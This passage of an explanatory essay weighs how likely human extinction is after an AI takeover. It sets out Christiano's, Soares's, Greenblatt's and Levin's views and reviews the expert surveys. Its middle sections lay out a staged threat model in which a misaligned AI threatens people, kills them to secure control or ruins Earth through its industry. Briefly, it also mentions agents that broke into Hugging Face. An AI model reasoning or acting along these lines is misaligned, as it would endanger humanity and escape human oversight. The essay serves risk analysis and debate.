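Christiano agrees that AIs may kill people to win a conflict, but he expects the most dangerous conflict to be between AIs. He named such a conflict as the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Even a few days' lead can matter in a race, so an AI that would otherwise leave Earth alone might strip it for resources to fight a war.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He attributes his disagreement with Christiano to different beliefs about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one system quickly pulls ahead of every rival, there is little time for a war, and the outcome for humans depends on what that system wants. If several systems advance together, the danger Christiano describes is much more serious.

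Other participants in the thread disputed whether competing AIs would keep one another from harming humans. One expected them to cooperate against people despite their rivalry, as colonial powers fought each other but still conquered other peoples. Another suggested that they might agree to divide the universe and leave humans out of the negotiations. A sceptic replied that coordination is difficult for anyone, and that AIs might not find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people.

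The agreement offers limited reassurance, because peace among AIs would remove only one motive for ruining Earth. But if the AIs cared even slightly about humans, peace would make them more likely to save us. If the AIs did fight, the battles would probably leave human survivors somewhere, as in RAND's cases. An industrial race would be more dangerous to humanity, because each side would have a reason to keep expanding long after the damage to Earth was obvious.

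### Why a weaker AI may be more dangerous

The danger from an AI through the obstacle route probably rises and then falls as the AI becomes more powerful. Suppose an AI compares what it would lose by killing everyone with what it would lose by letting them live, each as a share of everything it could hope to obtain. The figures for the first two stages are invented to show the pattern.

| Stage | Loss from killing everyone | Loss from letting them live | Choice on grounds of security | Effect of its industry |
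|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on human workers | 100% | 10% | Spare most people | Small |
| Can maintain itself but is not yet secure | 1% | 5% | Kill them | Local, but growing |
| Secure, with a vast industry | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | No strong reason either way | Could make Earth uninhabitable |

At the first stage, humans are a serious threat, but the AI needs them. In discussing engineered diseases, RAND points out that the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. Such an AI could still kill a great many people. One of Christiano's examples is an AI that threatens humans to force them to back down, and then carries out its threats.

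The obstacle route is most dangerous in the second stage, when the AI no longer needs people but can't yet be sure of controlling them, and may have no gentler method that works. The 1 per cent in the table includes the risk that an attack fails and provokes the survivors. One commenter on Soares's post thought that the first AI to try to exterminate humanity might well lack the ability. A failed attempt could kill millions, but it would warn everyone else while they could still respond.

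At the third stage, humans can hardly hurt the AI, so it has little reason to attack them, but its industry is now large enough to kill them as a by-product. This danger grows with the AI's power, although the most powerful AI could also most easily avoid the damage by working in space.

An AI that became superintelligent almost overnight, as in the faster version of Sable's story, would spend little time at the middle stage. A slow rise would prolong that stage and give humans more chances to intervene, but their ability to intervene would also give the AI a reason to kill them.

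## Expert surveys and estimates of how likely extinction is

Most published estimates of AI risk give one number for several different disasters. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt instead assumed that misaligned AIs had taken over and estimated separately how likely each cause was to kill everyone. He described the notes as "pretty low-effort", and his inputs are guesses, but he wrote them down, so a reader can change one and see how the result changes.

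He counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. His definition of death includes changing someone so much without their consent that they become a very different person.

### Greenblatt's calculation

The largest part of the estimate concerns death from the AIs' industrial expansion:

1. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a slight reason to keep humans alive, either because they care or because somebody else would reward them.
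2. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or locked in a race. This leaves 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about a 70 per cent chance that the reason exists and suffices.
3. He thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance of much stronger concern, which lowers the 20 per cent to about 15. The result rises to 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72.
4. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more.

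He estimates about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, and a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He then adds the other causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| An active wish to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including efforts to keep power afterwards | 5% |
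| Total, as Greenblatt rounds it | About 25% |

In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points. Overall, he therefore expects about half of the people alive at the time to die.

Only the first cause closely matches the by-product route. Deaths during the takeover mostly fit the obstacle route, and an AI that wants to kill people isn't indifferent to them. By Greenblatt's figures, indifference therefore accounts for most of the extinction risk after a takeover, but extinction is still much less likely than survival.

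### The input that matters most

A commenter on the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of the AIs caring "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The commenter gave about 1 per cent to a preference acquired in training, 1 per cent to an implicit bargain with humans in parallel quantum worlds where AI had turned out as intended, and 5 to 10 per cent to aliens who might pay for living humans.

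Greenblatt doesn't explain how he gets from a 25 per cent chance of many deaths to a 15 per cent chance of extinction. But he also gives a 15 per cent chance that AIs will have no reason at all to spare anyone, and he expects such AIs to kill everybody. The table assumes that his extinction figure comes from these AIs. It also keeps his 15 per cent chance that a slight reason to spare people isn't enough, and ignores his small allowance for AIs that expand slowly.

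| Chance that the AIs have a slight reason to spare people | Chance that expansion kills many people | Chance that expansion kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 28% | 15% |
| 50% | 58% | 50% |
| 15% (the reader's upper figure) | 87% | 85% |
| 10% (the reader's lower figure) | 92% | 90% |

The reading could be wrong. In Greenblatt's own estimate, expansion kills everyone in only three-fifths of the cases where it kills many. With that proportion, the reader's figures would still give a chance of extinction just over one half. No other input affects the result nearly as much. Doubling the estimate for an active wish to kill adds only 4 percentage points, and doubling the estimate for the takeover adds 5.

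Christiano would reject the last two rows. In his 2023 comment on Soares's post, he wrote that he could see the chance of an AI caring a bit about humans falling to 50 per cent, but not to 10. None of these numbers was measured, so going from a 15 per cent chance of extinction to a 90 per cent chance depends on a judgement about AI motives that nobody yet knows how to check.

### Levin's case for all or nothing

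John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, argued in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly all of them. He reasons that people would resist desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil. They might defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage. If they failed, it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

Levin argues that an AI could kill billions incidentally and leave the rest alive only if it disempowered everyone almost at once. It would also need a very particular level of concern for people, enough to choose a less efficient way of taking power that left people alive but too little to stop it from killing billions. He adds that societies can hold out for a long time and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths down in an epidemic until they run out of capacity, and an army can protect civilians until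 it loses.

His argument is plausible for an AI that is only moderately stronger than humanity. If the AI is so strong that resistance can't hurt it, resistance gives it little reason to hunt survivors. Levin also points out that about half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the people on board. That comparison is weaker, because passengers suffer the same impact in the same place. Humans live on every continent, and RAND's researchers found scattered survivors the hardest to kill.

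Levin's estimates cover futures with and without a takeover:

- a 29 per cent chance of extinction, or of a tiny number of people surviving in zoo-like conditions
- an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills more than 1 per cent of people but fewer than 99 per cent
- a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent.

Levin says this comes to about 89 per cent expected fatalities given a takeover, compared with Greenblatt's 50. He doesn't show the calculation, but if a takeover means only the first two cases, and half of humanity dies on average in the second, the result is (29 + 4)/37, or 89 per cent. If Levin did calculate it that way, he left out every takeover that kills almost nobody. Greenblatt includes those, so they may disagree partly because they define a takeover differently.

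Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would be rational enough to compare a month's delay with the galaxies it might lose. He thinks AI systems that defy people today have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit this description only partly, because they pursued a sensible plan based on a false belief. Either kind of failure makes it less reassuring that an AI would lose very little by sparing humans, because the AI might never weigh that loss correctly.

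### Well-known figures and their conditions

In 2023, Christiano also thought an AI takeover was "reasonably likely" to involve billions of deaths, with a chance nearer 50 per cent than 99. This is the chance of billions of deaths if a takeover happens, not the chance of extinction, since billions of people could also survive.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also lists Christiano at about 50 per cent, along with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability of an AI disaster, which people use to mean anything from extinction to a permanently worse future. The paper lists Yudkowsky at almost 100 per cent, LeCun at 0, and Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies, at roughly 10 to 25. Its figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. The list shows how widely people differ,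 but averaging the figures would be misleading because the people on it weren't all answering the same question.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They campaign for a ban, so they evidently think the world could still avoid building one. According to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares said in September 2026 that he meant "literally everyone on the planet dying" and considered it the most likely outcome. Their near-certainty depends on the claim that an AI would not care about us, as well as on what an indifferent AI would do.

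Not all insiders at AI companies give a time period for their estimates of extinction risk. According to Scripps News, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech news site SMARTmania, reports two estimates with no time limit. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent. A reader therefore can't tell whether Irving is more pessimistic than Hubinger about the next ten years.

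Christiano may have become more pessimistic since 2023. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The statement is about disempowerment and includes no estimate of how many people would die.

### What AI researchers answer

In a survey, at least, many people answer the same question. AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace leads, has run the longest series. It collected answers for the latest edition in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The earlier editions had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

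*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

In the 2023 edition, 1,321 people answered the general question, which was about the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

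| | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled while the mean rose by only about 2 points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when the share answering 10 per cent or more passes one half. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that this share was between 38 and 51 per cent in 2023, depending on the wording. In 2024 it was 51 per cent across all wordings. A modest change in opinion could therefore have doubled the median.

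The answers also varied widely. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to defer to. He is right that a median of 10 per cent is not a consensus, but the survey is still evidence against the view that only a few activists take the danger seriously.

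### Extinction and disempowerment in one answer

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and expects no other disaster would answer 10 per cent to the general question. So would one who thinks extinction is almost impossible but sees a 10 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control and live on in comfort. AI Impacts can't tell from this answer which view a researcher holds.

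Greenblatt's and Levin's figures illustrate how much this matters. Suppose the median 10 per cent referred entirely to AI takeovers. With Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction given a takeover, the overall chance of extinction would be 2.5 per cent. On the reading above, Levin's figures imply about 78 per cent if leaving a few humans in the zoo counts as extinction, which would make the overall chance nearly 8 per cent.

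Even that assumes too much, because the question covers any cause. Someone can give a high answer because they fear that terrorists will use AI to design a disease, or that AI might lead to a nuclear war, while completely dismissing the argument from atoms. The answers are therefore very little help in judging the danger from an indifferent superintelligence. A sceptic can't cite the low ones as evidence that it wouldn't be deadly, because a researcher may agree that it would be and still answer 1 per cent, expecting that nobody will build one.

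AI Impacts came closer to the argument about indifference when it asked which scenarios of the next thirty years deserved concern. According to Portfolio, 46 per cent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals, while 83 per cent worried about false information such as deepfakes. These figures measure concern rather than the probability of extinction, and an AI with badly set goals would not necessarily be indifferent to humans.

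In 2023, AI Impacts also asked a separate group about extinction or disempowerment from human *inability to control* advanced AI. This question is narrower than the general one, since loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster. Yet AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives a higher median for it, 10 per cent instead of 5. Naming a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. A consistent group could not think a disaster from one cause more likely than a disaster from any cause, so the difference shows that people do not hold these estimates firmly.

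### Forecasters and smaller catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in which forecasters estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The experts' median answers depended strongly on how fast AI improves by 2030.

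| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, making it closer to the superintelligence in the argument from atoms. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent if progress is rapid. Some forecasters gave lower figures because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

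*Introducing LEAP*, a post about the same panel, reports that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance and slow progress 28 per cent. If the risk in the remaining cases falls between the figures in the two columns, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4 and 8 per cent. This range is only a rough guide because it mixes averages with medians, and a critic who read the full report argued that the post misdescribes the answers about the scenarios.

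A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would still leave more than 7 billion people alive. The institute had asked about extinction separately in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and a 12 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of people. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent and about 2 per cent. Both groups thus considered extinction several times less likely than mass death, which fits Greenblatt's picture better than Levin's.

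Comparing any two such studies requires checking how large a disaster each one covers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so this result is not directly comparable with the estimates in the table, though it sounds far more alarming.

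### Why experts disagree

An expert can know how to build AI systems without knowing the arguments about their goals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis behind premise 3. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control.

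*The Economics of p(doom)* takes this as evidence that experts disagree partly because some have had less exposure to the main safety arguments. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Some experts might also know the idea but not its name. Still, if most researchers have never encountered a central thesis of the argument from atoms, their estimates, high or low, don't reflect a considered judgment of it.

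### Who answers, and how the question sounds

Ten per cent of the people invited to the 2024 survey responded, so the views of the rest could change almost any result. Of those who responded, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. With no information about the others, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 per cent, though the extremes are unlikely. The response rate was 15 per cent in 2023, and AI Impacts describes steps it took to reduce the bias. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names.

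Selection affects smaller groups much more strongly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Irving and Nanda. According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams were over-represented.

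Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 survey and the organisation behind it. Asking people for a probability pushes them to give one, even if they had never considered the matter. An open question can give a very different impression. Portfolio mentions another study in which only 3 per cent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can think a disaster 10 per cent likely and still worry more about something that is already happening.

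Wording also strongly affects forecasts of AI progress. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of labour, the median date was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as a framing effect. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey. Researchers have also moved their date for machines outperforming humans at every task, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest. If they are this unsure when such machines will arrive, their estimates of what the machines would do deserve even less trust.

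### Forecasts that nobody can score

Unlike weather forecasters, who learn from their errors every week, people who estimate the chance of human extinction have no track record, and no one would survive to be rewarded for a correct prediction. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable to differ from religious ones. Her objection is fair when applied to the headline percentages. It applies less to the steps in the argument behind them, since researchers can test whether training produces concern for people or whether an agent harms outsiders to finish a task.

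Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. If someone spreads a 50 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 evenly over the years, the risk in any single year is less than 1 per cent. A year of survival is then almost as likely under that forecast as under LeCun's forecast of zero.
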